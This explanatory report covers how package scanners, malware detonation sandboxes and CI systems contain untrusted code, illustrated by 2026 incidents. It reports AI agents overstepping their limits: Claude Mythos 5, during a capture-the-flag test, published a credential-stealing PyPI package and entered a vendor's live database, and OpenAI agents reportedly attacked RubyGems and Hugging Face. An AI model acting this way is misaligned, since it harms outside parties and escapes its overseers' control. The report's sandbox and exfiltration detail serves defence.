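# AI agents and the security and build services that run untrusted code

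## Services that run code from strangers

Package scanners, malware sandboxes and software build systems are meant to run programs from people their operators do not know. A scanner installs newly published software to see whether it does harm, and a build system compiles and tests changes that outsiders propose. In 2026 AI agents (language models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell or a browser) gained access to real companies' systems through several such services. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one case, in which a security company's scanner installed a package that the AI model Claude had written and published. The package leaked the company's credentials to Claude, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder act as a user or a service. Claude had not targeted the company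 and did not know that it existed.

Engineers call such code untrusted because the operator running it has no reason to trust its author. Most of it is harmless, but the operator has to design the service to handle the code that isn't. PyPI, the public registry from which Python developers install packages, held more than 590,500 packages in December 2024, according to *DySec* (2025), a paper on malware detection. Reports up to July 2024 had identified 7,127 packages as malicious, equal to about 1.2% of the December total.

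### Why the code has to run

Static analysis checks a program by inspecting its code without running it. *Pack-A-Mal* (2025), which presents a tool for examining packages, describes this approach as fast and light on resources. But some programs unpack their working parts only once they start, or download them later, so their published code reveals little about what they do. Static analysis also has a theoretical limit. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, shows that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether that program will ever behave in some given way.

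Dynamic analysis runs the program and records what it does. Installing a package can execute code from its author before anyone uses the package. *eDySec* (2026), a follow-up to *DySec*, values dynamic analysis because it gives a direct view of what happens during and after installation. Dynamic analysis uses more computing resources than static analysis, and it shows only what the program did in that run. Some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and delays its harmful steps until the analysis is over. *DySec* finds this weakness even in methods that combine several kinds of inspection.

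Build systems run code to find out whether a program still works with a developer's proposed change. The real test is to build the changed program and run it, so the machine executes whatever the proposal contains, whether or not anyone suspects the developer.

### The kinds of service

A package scanner checks the packages people publish to a registry. One public example is *Package Analysis*, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It records which files a package opens, which addresses it contacts and which commands it runs, and it tracks changes over time to detect when a previously safe package starts to act differently. According to its documentation, the system monitors registries and queues each new package, a worker (a machine that takes jobs from the queue) runs the package in a sandbox, and a database stores the results. PyPI alone receives more than 500 malware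 reports a month, according to *eDySec*.

A detonation sandbox does the same for any suspicious file, such as an email attachment or a program found on an infected computer. Analysts "detonate" the file, meaning they run it deliberately to see what happens. *pokiSEC* (Avina, Hariprasad and Chaudhary, 2025) lists what an analyst hopes to observe: new processes, altered system settings, files that the malware drops, attempts to gain higher privileges, and outbound network traffic. Analysts want strong isolation and a fast way to return to a clean state, because they often run a file many times.

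Continuous integration, or CI, is the automatic building and testing of each proposed change to a program. The sequence of steps is a CI pipeline, and the machine that runs them is a runner. Everyone involved in CI knows that strangers' code will run. In *Hugging Face Hacked*, an article in a cloud-computing trade magazine, Chizhik (2026) says that teams therefore harden CI with dedicated runners, limited permissions and controlled network access. CI in general is less well protected than this, but CI teams know they should meet that standard.

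Workers that process uploads are the least obvious of these services. A user uploads a dataset or a package, and a machine in the background converts it, previews it or builds documentation from it. Some data formats contain code or trigger it, even though the operator thinks of the upload as data. In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on a processing worker at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models and datasets. Chizhik argues that such a worker uses nearly the same technology as a CI runner, and that the main difference is that its operator is less aware of running untrusted code. He also acknowledges that researchers include code with their datasets on purpose, so that colleagues can reproduce the same preparation steps, and that a blanket ban would slow them badly.

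### Four conditions

The services differ in purpose, but the same four conditions recur in the 2026 incidents:

1. Anyone can submit, or anyone with a free account.
2. The service executes what people submit.
3. Something valuable lies within reach of the running code: a credential, a private file, a neighbouring machine.
4. A route out exists, by which the code can send away what it finds or fetch further instructions.

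Open submission is very hard to give up. When Google (2022) announced its support for the Package Analysis project, it contrasted package registries with mobile app stores, which can scan contributions and reject bad ones. Registries have few resources to review thousands of daily updates, and they have to let anyone contribute freely because that openness is their purpose. Operators can slow abuse with account checks and quick removals, but malicious packages will still arrive.

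That leaves three conditions: the service executes the code, the machine holds something valuable, and the code has a route out. Removing any one of them limits the harm. A scanner that only reads packages never runs the attacker's code, but it misses whatever shows up only at run time. If the scanner runs packages on a machine with no credentials and no access to private systems, the attacker gains only a nearly empty computer. If the machine cannot send traffic to the outside, the code cannot send out any secrets it finds. None of these measures is enough alone. Code with no route out can still damage whatever it can reach, and an attacker can use an empty machine with an open network connection to attack others.

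Credentials deserve the most attention because a copied key usually works from another machine until it expires or someone revokes it. What a thief can do with the key depends on its scope, the set of actions it permits. Chizhik asks why a worker that handles other people's data would hold keys to a whole cluster (a group of machines that an operator manages as one system). The worker needs to read from storage, write performance figures and perhaps reach a software registry, and one broad credential is less trouble to manage than several narrow ones. This is an outside reading of a short company statement, but the habit is familiar to people who have run such systems.

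Egress is network traffic that leaves an environment. Operators often leave it open for good reasons. A build has to download its dependencies, and a malware analyst wants to know which addresses a sample contacts. The analyst can record an attempted connection and still block it, but then won't see what the malware would have downloaded next. Every restriction on egress therefore removes some function, which probably explains why so many services allow more egress than they need.

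A foothold is access that lets an intruder keep acting on a system or move on to others. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an intruder first ran code on one worker, then gained control of the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials there, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The flaw in dataset processing gave the intruder a foothold only on the worker, and the later damage depended on what the intruder could reach from there.

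### What separates the code from its host

A sandbox is any environment meant to limit what the code inside can reach or change. Engineers build sandboxes in several ways, some much stronger than others. Much of the difference depends on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and network connections. A program opens a file or sends a message by making a request to the kernel.

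Containers are the lightest of the common methods. A container is a group of ordinary processes that the host's kernel gives a private view of the system, with its own files, list of processes and network settings. It starts almost at once and uses little memory. The kernel enforces the separation between the code and the host, but the host and all its containers share that kernel, so a serious flaw in it can expose them all. Package Analysis uses reinforced containers built on gVisor, Google software that puts a second, simplified kernel between the contained program and the real one, so that most of the program's requests never reach the real kernel. Avina and colleagues consider containers alone insufficient for malware work, partly because analysts usually want to watch malware act on a complete operating system.

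A virtual machine supplies that complete system. Software called a hypervisor simulates a whole computer, including a processor, memory, a disk and a network card. A separate operating system, called the guest, runs on it with its own kernel. Malware that takes over the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To reach the host, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in one of the simulated devices, which is a much smaller target than a full kernel. However, conventional virtual machines take longer to start and reset, and they use more memory. pokiSEC tries to ease these drawbacks by placing a virtual machine inside a container whose temporary storage disappears when the container stops.

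A micro-VM has its own kernel, like a full virtual machine, but strips out most other components and has only a handful of simulated devices. It starts in a fraction of a second and is typically deleted after running one job. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services released in 2018, is a well-known example. A micro-VM separates code from the host in the same way as a full virtual machine, with a boundary that the processor's hardware helps enforce, but it has fewer components that could contain a flaw. This makes micro-VMs attractive for services that run very many short, untrusted jobs.

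Avina and colleagues give a simple model of why fewer components should make an escape less likely. They add up a configuration's exposed components, weighted by risk, to get an attack-surface score S. If usable flaws occur at random at a rate λ per unit of S, the chance of an escape is at most 1 − exp(−λS). With invented numbers, a λS of 0.2 gives a ceiling of about 18%, and halving S lowers it to about 9.5%. The model does not yield real-world probabilities, and they do not claim that it does, but it supports removing devices the job does not need.

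They also break the risk to the host into a product:

Pr[compromise] = Pr[escape] × Pr[reach | escape] × Pr[persist | escape and reach]

Escape means breaking out of the sandbox, reach means being able to affect the host or its neighbours once out, and persistence means surviving the sandbox's deletion. Because the three terms are multiplied together, reducing any one of them to near zero protects the host. Disposable environments mainly reduce persistence.

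The formula begins with an escape from the sandbox, so it leaves out an important kind of harm, the kind that needs no escape. Anthropic's account of the scanner leak describes no escape. The package's code ran during an ordinary installation and could reach credentials. Stronger isolation would have helped only if the credentials had been kept outside the sandbox. Deleting the sandbox afterwards doesn't undo such a leak, because the copied key still works.

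### Directed agents and misbehaving agents

An AI agent can attack a service because a human attacker has told it to. An agent can also exceed its instructions by taking unauthorised action against outsiders while doing a legitimate task. The main 2026 incidents are mostly of the second kind, though some fit it less clearly than others.

On 11 May 2026, AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby programming language. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attribute the uploads to internal OpenAI agents working on web-lookup tasks, which did not call for an attack. They based this on the public packages alone and had no record of the agents' reasoning. Claude's case was less clear-cut, because Anthropic had told it to attack something as part of a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise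 in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden text. Claude was at fault for attacking real systems outside the exercise.

People disagree about how much an agent must know before its behaviour counts as exceeding instructions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each of its 44 entries by how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond its intended scope. Claude repeatedly stated that it was inside a simulation, and in July Anthropic treated the incident as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September Anthropic revised that judgement, finding biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuit of the task, but still no sign of goals beyond the one assigned.

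The operator of a scanner or a build system often can't tell whether a person directed an attack or an AI agent acted on its own. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to study when it published its disclosure on 16 July, and it described an attacker using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats the episode as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

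The defences are therefore largely the same. Removing credentials from a worker's reach and blocking its outbound connections both work whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. Elastic calls the path through Hugging Face familiar and says its existing detection rules already cover such behaviour. Elastic sells security software and so has an interest in saying this, but the sequence from worker to credentials to neighbouring clusters is indeed an old one. Defenders may still need to revise their assumptions about the attacker. OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated operations need continuous human direction.

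A model's developer can respond to a human attacker by refusing service, screening requests for misuse and helping the police. If the developer's own agent misbehaves during a test, the developer can train it better, close the test environment properly and have someone watch the run. A misbehaving agent may also respond to information that would not deter a criminal. When Anthropic replayed parts of one incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with it significantly less often.

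## Package scanners and the 2026 PyPI incident

A package scanner has to install software that nobody has vouched for, often within minutes of its release. In July 2026, Claude's package reached one such scanner, which leaked its owner's credentials.

### From a new release to a verdict

*Package Analysis* detects packages through a companion project, Package Feeds, which monitors PyPI, npm (the main JavaScript registry) and other registries for changes and passes on the details in a standard format. Each package then joins a queue for analysis, and the results go into a database that the public can query. In *Introducing Package Analysis*, Brown and Wheeler (2022) announced the first prototype, which had found more than 200 malicious packages on PyPI and npm in a month of scanning.

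Many scanners read a package's code before they run it. SafeDep's *Dynamic Malware Analysis of Open Source Packages at Scale* describes how the company, which monitors several registries, matches the code against known patterns, lists the risky things the package can do, such as starting other programs, and has language models look for malicious passages. It is hard to judge from these findings whether a package is malicious, because many honest packages also open network connections or read files.

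GuardDog, a free scanner from the monitoring company Datadog, has one set of rules for what a package can do and another for signs of bad intent, such as the names of files that usually hold passwords (Datadog, *Introducing GuardDog 3.0*, 2026). It counts any place in the code that matches both as a risk. It then scores the package out of 10 on four factors: the severity of the worst risk (30%), how specific the matched code is to malware (30%), how complete the chain of attack looks (20%) and how sophisticated it looks (20%). A package that scores above 7 is probably malicious, and one below 5 is probably harmless.

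Datadog designed the score to deal with false alarms, a long-standing problem for static scanners. An older Chainguard study, *Hunting malware on package repositories*, found double-digit false-positive rates and concluded that the tools it tested weren't ready to run automatically on a registry like PyPI. If ten malicious releases arrive among a thousand harmless ones, a tool that catches all ten but wrongly flags 10% of the rest raises 110 alarms, 100 of them false. Chainguard suggested running the code in a sandbox as one way to do better.

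*Pack-A-Mal* builds on Package Analysis and divides the sandbox run into three phases. The worker installs the package, imports it (loads it into a program, as a developer would) and then runs any executable files the installation left behind. Throughout, the tool traces system calls (the program's requests to the kernel) to reconstruct the package's behaviour. It then checks this record against a list of rules and raises an alert if, for example, the package read a stored login key.

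This can catch packages whose code looks unremarkable. Google gives the example of a Python package that attacked the desktop version of the chat program Discord. Analysts noticed its unusual network requests and then found that it had downloaded a backdoor and installed it into Discord.

Sandbox runs also miss some malicious behavior. The default run in Package Analysis lasts 10 seconds, and Pack-A-Mal kept that setting, so both miss anything a package does after that. SafeDep started by monitoring only installation. It acknowledges that some malicious packages act only when a program calls a particular function, and that calling every function in every package would require guessing sensible inputs and take too much computing. The records are also noisy. SafeDep's system stored more than 12 million events in its first two weeks. Ordinary installations start compilers and send out usage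 statistics, and at that volume SafeDep could not tell such traffic from malware contacting its controller.

Package Analysis runs its dynamic analysis in two nested containers. The outer container holds the analysis program, which starts an inner container under gVisor and installs the package there. This separates the suspicious code from the program that records it. However, according to the *Package Analysis* documentation, the outer container needs elevated privileges on the host to start the inner one. It would therefore be a weak second barrier if code escaped the inner container, and gVisor supplies most of the protection.

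### Why installing a package can run its code

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic Incident*, explains that a Python package can run arbitrary code from its author during installation, through setup scripts, and again when a program imports it. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, analyses packages for malware and sells protection against such attacks, but this point is uncontroversial. Packages from npm and RubyGems can also run code when they are installed and imported.

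Installers run the author's script because some packages contain parts in a language such as C that must be compiled for the machine at hand, and only the author knows how to do that. The script runs with the rights of the user or service that started the installation, so if they can read a file of passwords, the script can too. Ready-built packages mostly skip this step because the installer only has to copy files into place, but their code still runs when they are first imported.

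A malicious package can sometimes run its code without being imported. In November 2026, someone published two malicious releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. Cornelißen (2026), in *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert*, reports that their code ran every time Python started, even if no program used the package.

A scanning service that installs a package on an ordinary machine before examining it in a sandbox has already run the package author's code by the time the examination starts. Because of this risk, Packj, another free scanner, comes with a warning that users should trace an installation only inside a container or a virtual machine.

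A scanner that never runs package code is safer, but not entirely safe, because it still has to unpack and parse files that may be hostile. GuardDog is purely static by choice, but Datadog says outsiders had reported several flaws over the years that could have let a specially made package read or write files on the scanning machine, or run code there. Since version 3.0, released in June 2026, GuardDog by default unpacks and parses packages in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network.

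### How scanners contain what they run

The demonstration in *Pack-A-Mal* shows that isolating the sandbox is only part of the problem. Its developers took a version of a popular Solana cryptocurrency library that had been compromised to steal wallet keys, added a component that stole other files, and ran the result in their sandbox. The tool recorded the commands, network connections and system calls, and raised alerts. The screenshot of these results also shows the attacker's server receiving a login key and a private key from inside the sandbox.

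The developers had presumably planted those keys for the test. Nothing broke out of the container, and the analysis worked. But the malware also stole the keys in the same run, because the sandbox contained them and had a connection to the outside. A scanner set up this way with real credentials would correctly identify the malware and still lose the credentials.

Several vendors have described how they avoid this. SafeDep runs each package in a container inside another container, on dedicated machines, and gives those containers no secrets. It blocks connections from the sandbox to its own local network but lets the package reach the internet. Its threat list gives no mitigation for malware that lets an attacker control the sandbox interactively, because SafeDep wants to observe this behavior. It relies on a strict time limit and an otherwise empty container. It also accepts that a flaw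 in the virtual-machine software would expose the company's whole infrastructure.

Sharma describes similar rules at StepSecurity. Each package must run in a fresh sandbox that holds no credentials giving access to anything valuable, and a monitor must record every outgoing connection, process and file access. PolySwarm, which sells a scanner for software that companies are about to deploy, installs and imports packages inside a Firecracker micro-VM with a real network connection. It also puts decoy credentials in the sandbox. These give access to nothing, and a package that sends them out is almost certainly malicious.

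The three designs use different sandbox boundaries, from nested containers to micro-VMs, but their handling of credentials is much more similar. None cuts the sandbox off from the internet completely, so they all depend on the sandbox containing nothing worth sending out. However, these are vendors' descriptions of their own products, and a company with a careless design has little reason to publish it.

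The rule about credentials is harder to follow than it sounds, because a scanner's worker normally needs a key to collect jobs from a queue and store results. That key has to exist near where the package runs. In a nested design, the operator can keep the key with the analysis program and pass only the package into the inner sandbox. If the operator instead installs the package in the worker's own environment, the package's code can read whatever the worker can, including the key.

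### The Claude Mythos 5 incident

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task, one of the cybersecurity tests it runs before releasing a model. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercise. The prompt told Claude to retrieve a hidden text from a machine at a fictional company and stated that Claude had no internet access. Claude did have access, because a misconfiguration had left a route to the internet open. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look.

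Claude found a document in the fictional company's files with instructions for employees to install a certain Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, so Claude decided to publish one containing code that would collect credentials, and to wait for the company's machine to install it. Security specialists have known for years about this type of weakness, in which an organisation refers to a name it doesn't own in a public registry and a stranger claims the name. Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution but finds it plausible. It would have been a reasonable answer inside a closed exercise.

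Publishing the package on the real PyPI was an attack on whoever installed it. Claude noted early on that this would be true if the registry were real, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It had settled on the plan by about its 70th action out of 1,881, but didn't publish the package until about the 1,400th. It spent most of the actions in between getting an account, which included failed attempts to obtain money. Anthropic said in July that a human participant would probably have realised from the effort involved that this was no longer an exercise.

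Claude eventually published three versions of the package, and 15 hosts outside the exercise installed it. One was a malware scanner at a security company. As the scanner installed the package, the hidden code ran and sent the company's access credentials to a collection point that Claude had set up. Claude then used the credentials to enter the company's live database, which required no undiscovered software flaw because the credentials were valid.

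Claude had been trying to reach an invented company and did not know that the vendor existed. The vendor installed the package only because it routinely installed new packages from PyPI. When scanners began to install the package, Claude took them for scripted characters in the exercise. PyPI then removed the package, and Claude was preparing another malicious one when its session timed out.

Anthropic has not named the vendor. The description fits many companies, including StepSecurity, so people asked Sharma whether the vendor was his company. StepSecurity received written confirmation from Anthropic that it was not among the three organisations affected by the incidents disclosed in July.

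Accounts of how long the package stayed online differ. Anthropic's July report says roughly one hour, and its September report says PyPI removed the package within an hour. Hakan (2026) checked PyPI's public records for the journalist's newsletter *Edition 14* and found that the package went up on 18 July and that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes. Quarantine stops people from installing a package while PyPI's administrators decide what to do with it, so the final removal may have come later, which would reconcile the figures. Hakan also found 19 downloads that day through pip, the standard Python installer, while Anthropic reported 15 hosts. The two numbers can differ because a machine can download a package without running it, or download more than one of its three versions.

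Eighteen minutes is a fast response but not an extraordinary one. Cornelißen gives about 31 and 8 minutes for the two Agent Framework releases in November. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) reports that malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models, stayed up for about three hours in March 2026. LiteLLM gets about 3.4 million downloads a day, or more than 400,000 in an average three hours, although not all of them would have fetched the bad versions. Claude's package was new and had no users. Its quick removal protected ordinary developers well but did not protect the scanners, which try to fetch new packages first.

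Reports differ on who deserves credit for the removal. Anthropic's July report attributes it to PyPI's automatic security systems. Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), an Austrian newspaper report, credits a security specialist in Vienna with spotting the malware and warning others. Both could be true if an outside warning triggered PyPI's systems. Individuals hunt for malicious packages on PyPI alongside the companies. CERT.at's *Hobby hunter notes* (2024) is an account by one such person, who works for Austria's computer emergency team and does this on the side.

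### Anthropic's two accounts of the 15 hosts

In its July report, Anthropic wrote that the package had run on "15 real systems". It identified one as a security company's scanner but did not describe the other 14. Anthropic believed the leak happened because the scanner "treated PyPI packages as safe to install".

In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic said it now believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which were deliberately looking for new packages and installing them in sandboxes to check them. It did not repeat the remark about treating packages as safe.

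The change affects who appears to have been at risk. Writing the day after the July report, Sharma attributed the 15 installations to automated systems that treat a package's presence on PyPI as evidence that it is safe. He advised companies to place a screening service between the public registry and their own builds, so that hour-old packages never reach those builds. This is sensible advice for a company that builds software, but if the September account is right, it would not have stopped any of the 15 installations, because those machines installed the package to find out whether it was dangerous. For scanners, Sharma instead recommends keeping lasting credentials out of the environment and monitoring outgoing connections.

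The September account is also more plausible on its face. A person had no reason to install a package that was minutes old, had no users and appeared only in a fictional company's documents, but scanners install everything. Anthropic still presents the account as a belief, and a few of the hosts could have belonged to something else, such as a company copying the whole registry for its own use.

The cause of the leak at the vendor is less certain, but there are at least two possibilities. The vendor might have installed packages on a normal worker and used a sandbox only for a later stage, on the assumption that installing was harmless. Or it might have installed them in a sandbox that contained working credentials, perhaps so that the sandbox could store its own results. The July wording fits the first explanation slightly better, while the September description of vendors installing packages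 "in sandboxed environments" fits the second. In either case, keeping credentials where the installing process couldn't read them would have prevented the break-in. Blocking unknown destinations would also have stopped this leak, but it would have limited the analysis somewhat.

### What the leak implies about other scanners

If all 15 hosts were scanners and one of them leaked credentials, the observed rate is 1 in 15, or 6.7%. Fifteen scanners are too few to estimate the industry's rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 32%. If the true rate were at the lower end, 15 scanners would produce one or more leaks only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, they would produce no more than one leak only 2.5% of the time.

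It is more useful to turn the question round and ask how likely such an incident was, given some rate. If each scanner leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 15 leaks is

1 − (1 − p)^15

| Probability that a given scanner leaks | At least one leak in 15 | Exactly one leak in 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 14% | 13% |
| 5% | 54% | 37% |
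| 10% | 79% | 34% |
| 30% | 99.5% | 3% |

All the vendors fetch a new package at about the same time, so its publisher benefits from the weakest scanner among them. If one scanner in 100 has a leak, a malicious package fetched by 15 scanners has a 14% chance of reaching at least one that leaks. At one in 1,000, the chance falls to 1.5%, which is small for a single package.

The interval is, if anything, too narrow, because of how the case came to light. Anthropic searched its records for signs that Claude had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off, and in July it reported the three incidents in which Claude had then gained unauthorised access to real systems. If all 15 scanners had been sound, the package would have given Claude nothing to break into, and Anthropic might not have reported the run. Allowing for this leaves the upper end of the interval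 at about 31%, but the lower end drops to zero. If the run became public only because a scanner leaked, any public report of it would include at least one leak, so seeing one leak cannot rule out a very low rate.

The count of 15 may also be wrong. Anthropic refers to both 15 hosts and 15 third parties, but some vendors may run several machines. Machines at one company share a design, so they would tend to leak together or not at all. If the 15 hosts belonged to only eight companies, the interval for a company would run from 0.3% to 53%. The count may also leave out some of the best-protected scanners. If Anthropic based it on the traffic that came back to Claude, it would not include scanners that blocked outgoing connections.

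Whether runs are independent matters more to a vendor than the exact rate. The 1% or 0.1% could be the chance that any scanner leaks on any given run. At 0.1% per run, 15 scanners that each process 100 credential-stealing packages would have a 78% chance of at least one leak. Or the figure could be the share of scanners with a faulty design. In that case, processing 100 packages would be no more likely to produce a leak than processing one, because a faulty scanner would leak on every package and the others on none.

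The second picture is probably closer to the truth. A scanner's configuration determines where its credentials are kept, and that doesn't change from one package to the next. Any other package that looked in the same place and could reach an outside server would have obtained the same credentials as Claude's package. Malicious packages reach PyPI all the time, and many are written to steal credentials, so Claude may not have been the first to receive them.

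An operator can also look for a configuration fault in its own scanner, even without knowing how common such faults are across the industry. The vendor can place decoy credentials wherever the real ones are, submit a harmless test package, and see whether the decoys leak.

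## Malware detonation sandboxes

Package scanners check software from a few registries, but a detonation sandbox has to run almost anything that can carry malware, including Windows programs, office documents, scripts, archives and web pages. Companies buy these sandboxes as appliances for their own networks, get them with an antivirus subscription, or upload files to a public website. Commercial vendors publish few details of their designs, but CAPE, an open-source sandbox first released in 2016, has public documentation. Its developers built it on Cuckoo Sandbox, which began in 2010.

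### From intake to report

Many files reach a sandbox without anyone deciding to submit them. The security company FireEye sold a device that receives a copy of the traffic between a company's network and the internet. It extracts any file in transit, such as an email attachment, and checks it for malware (Ormandy, 2015). Anyone who can email an employee can therefore submit a file to the sandbox. *The Adventures of AV and the Leaky Sandbox* (Klein and Kotler, 2017) describes how antivirus software on individual computers classifies the clear cases itself and uploads doubtful files to the vendor's cloud. VirusTotal, a Google service, accepts uploads from the public and passes them to outside security companies' scanners.

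The FireEye device first compares traffic with lists of known threats. It then inspects each file without running it, using helper programs that decode different file types, and finally runs the file in a virtual machine.

CAPE uses a host, usually a Linux machine that runs the management software, and several guests, usually Windows virtual machines. Every analysis starts in a fresh guest. CAPE's documentation says that creating the guest is probably the most critical part of setting up a sandbox. The operator has to choose the operating system, its patches and the exact versions of other software, because a malicious document may work against only one version of a program. The documentation also suggests leaving browsing history, cookies and documents in the guest, so that the analyst can see a sample steal them. The operator has to invent this material, because a real saved login would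 recreate the conditions for the leak in the PyPI incident.

During the run, CAPE intercepts the sample's calls to Windows and keeps copies of the files it creates, changes or deletes. It also records network traffic, takes screenshots and saves the guest's memory. CAPE captures any hidden code the sample unpacks and tries to extract its settings. It then compares all this with signatures of known malware families. A report with no findings does not prove that the file is harmless, because the sample may have failed to run properly in a virtual machine.

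The operator then discards the guest or resets it. In pokiSEC, the virtual machine inside a disposable container, Avina and colleagues made this step the centre of the design. Avina and colleagues write the chance that malware outlasts a run as

Pr[persist] ≈ Pr[externalised state] × Pr[re-attachment]

Externalised state means the malware wrote something outside the disposable layer, for example to a folder shared with the host. Re-attachment presumably means a later run picks it up again. The pokiSEC paper therefore recommends sharing no host folders with the sandbox, or sharing them read-only. Its clean-up test ran a harmless file that antivirus products are designed to recognise, stopped the container, and found no trace of the file in the next one. The file made no attempt to survive, so the test is weak evidence about malware that does. pokiSEC also lacks most of CAPE's recording. For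 now the analyst watches a Windows desktop in a browser, and structured logs are left for future work.

A fresh machine for every file takes time. Windows needed about 25 seconds to start in pokiSEC on an Apple laptop, and the run itself comes on top of that. Avina and colleagues use a standard queueing formula to estimate the delay. If one machine can finish μ jobs an hour and jobs arrive at random at a rate of λ an hour, the average wait before a job starts is

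λ / (μ(μ − λ))

If each job takes five minutes on average, μ is 12 per hour. The average wait is then 5 minutes when six files arrive per hour, 25 minutes when ten arrive, and 55 minutes when eleven arrive. An operator who wants quick verdicts has to run many guests in parallel or keep each run short.

The delay between uploading a file and a sandbox running it varies a lot. Klein and Kotler saw antivirus vendors' sandboxes run their test files minutes to hours after upload. Some files ran again days or weeks later, perhaps because an analyst had looked at them by hand. Several vendors also seemed to share sandboxes, so a customer may not know which company will run an uploaded file, or when.

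### Real, simulated or no network

The operator also has to decide what happens when the sample tries to contact the internet. Cuckoo Sandbox's *Per-Analysis Network Routing* lists several options that the operator can set for each file, and CAPE also offers a choice per analysis. They come down to three:

| Network | What the analyst can see | What the sample can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Attempts to connect | Act only inside its own machine, unless it escapes |
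| Simulated | Attempts to connect, and what the sample sends to the fake services | Communicate only with the fake services |
| Real | The whole exchange, including anything the sample downloads | Send data out, receive instructions, attack other systems |

Cuckoo Sandbox can also send traffic through Tor or a VPN. Both conceal the operator's location, but the sample still has a real connection.

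Klein and Kotler acknowledge a good argument for giving a sandbox real internet access. Some malware is only a first stage that does little except download a second program. With a connection, the sandbox receives that program and may recognise it as a well-known threat, which also shows that the first file is malicious. A simulated service can't supply the second program, because only the attacker's server has it. Even a real connection may not reveal everything a program does, because some programs behave differently when observed.

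The disadvantage is that a person or an AI agent elsewhere can use the same connection to direct the code inside the guest. The vendors in the previous section accept this because their sandboxes contain nothing worth stealing. Klein and Kotler, of the security company SafeBreach, found a case where that precaution does not help.

A company may block its computers from the internet but let its antivirus software upload suspicious files to the vendor. Malware on one of those computers can't send data out directly. But if the antivirus software uploads a file containing the data, and the vendor runs that file in a sandbox with internet access, the file can send the data out from there. A sandbox can therefore leak secrets even if it held none before the sample arrived.

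Klein and Kotler tested ten antivirus products in February and March 2017, and the ones from Avira, ESET, Kaspersky and Comodo leaked data in this way. The other six may also have been vulnerable, since the tests were deliberately simple. Avira fixed the problem in ten and a half hours, and ESET and Comodo had fixed it by late May. Kaspersky instead told concerned customers that they could turn off uploads to its cloud sandbox, or that businesses could install a private version of the cloud service.

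Public analysis services had the same property. Klein and Kotler did not call it a vulnerability there, because nobody expects such a service to stop a sample from communicating. Joe Security changed its service within three and a half days. VirusTotal declined to change its service and said it connected its sandboxes to the internet "on purpose", to record traffic between malware and its controllers.

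As a compromise, Klein and Kotler proposed blocking the sandbox's internet connection only for files that originated inside the customer's network. A file that came from the internet and hasn't changed since cannot contain the customer's data. This keeps most of the value of a connected sandbox, but it depends on the antivirus software reliably identifying where each file came from. *Antivirus Software Cloud Use Exposes Customers to Data Exfiltration* (Lemos, 2017) reported no evidence that attackers had used the technique. Klein told Lemos there would probably never be a clear answer.

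### Flaws outside the virtual machine

A virtual machine confines only what runs inside it. The programs that open and decode a file before detonation often run outside the virtual machine, and a flaw in one of them can let the file execute code there.

Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich found such a flaw in FireEye's device in 2015. They worked for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown security flaws in widely used software. One of the device's helper programs was supposed to inspect a certain type of file without running it, but in some circumstances it executed code from the file. The code ran on the device itself, before the virtual machine was involved.

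An attacker could have exploited the first flaw just by sending an email, even if the recipient never opened it. The device had access to employees' messages, downloads and browsing, so Ormandy called it one of the most privileged machines on a network. In some installations it could also alter traffic. A second flaw let the researchers go from limited access to complete control of the device.

FireEye said it released an automatic remedy six hours after Google notified it, according to SecurityWeek's *FireEye Patches Critical Flaw Found by Google Researchers*. Ormandy confirms that customers had temporary protection within hours and a complete fix for the first flaw within two days. FireEye needed longer to fix the second flaw, so Ormandy withheld its details. The first flaw affected four product lines in their default settings. In September of that year, FireEye had patched several flaws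 reported by other researchers, including five reported by the German firm ERNW.

A disputed 2022 report about VirusTotal involved a similar weakness. Researchers at the security company Cysource said they had run commands within VirusTotal's platform by uploading a file that exploited a known flaw in a tool for reading file metadata. According to iTnews' *Google's VirusTotal service vulnerable for over eight months*, they gained access to more than 50 hosts on internal networks at Google and its partners.

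VirusTotal's founder, Bernardo Quintero, replied that the code had run only on outside security companies' systems, which receive samples from VirusTotal and execute them. He told The Hacker News (2022) that this was the intended behaviour and that VirusTotal itself used a version of the tool without the flaw. PortSwigger reports that he had explained this to the researchers the previous May and considered their published findings misleading.

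Quintero had a reputation to defend, but his account fits the way VirusTotal works, since the service does pass uploads to its partners. The account is less reassuring about the affected partners, which had not installed a fix that the tool's maintainers released on 13 April 2021. The seriousness of the case depends on whether those 50 hosts were disposable guests, where running such commands is part of normal analysis, or machines connected to a company's internal network, where it would be a breach.

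Stronger isolation for the detonation stage would not have prevented the FireEye flaw, and probably not the one at VirusTotal's partners. GuardDog now unpacks files in a restricted sandbox to guard against this kind of weakness.

### How often AI models escape from containers

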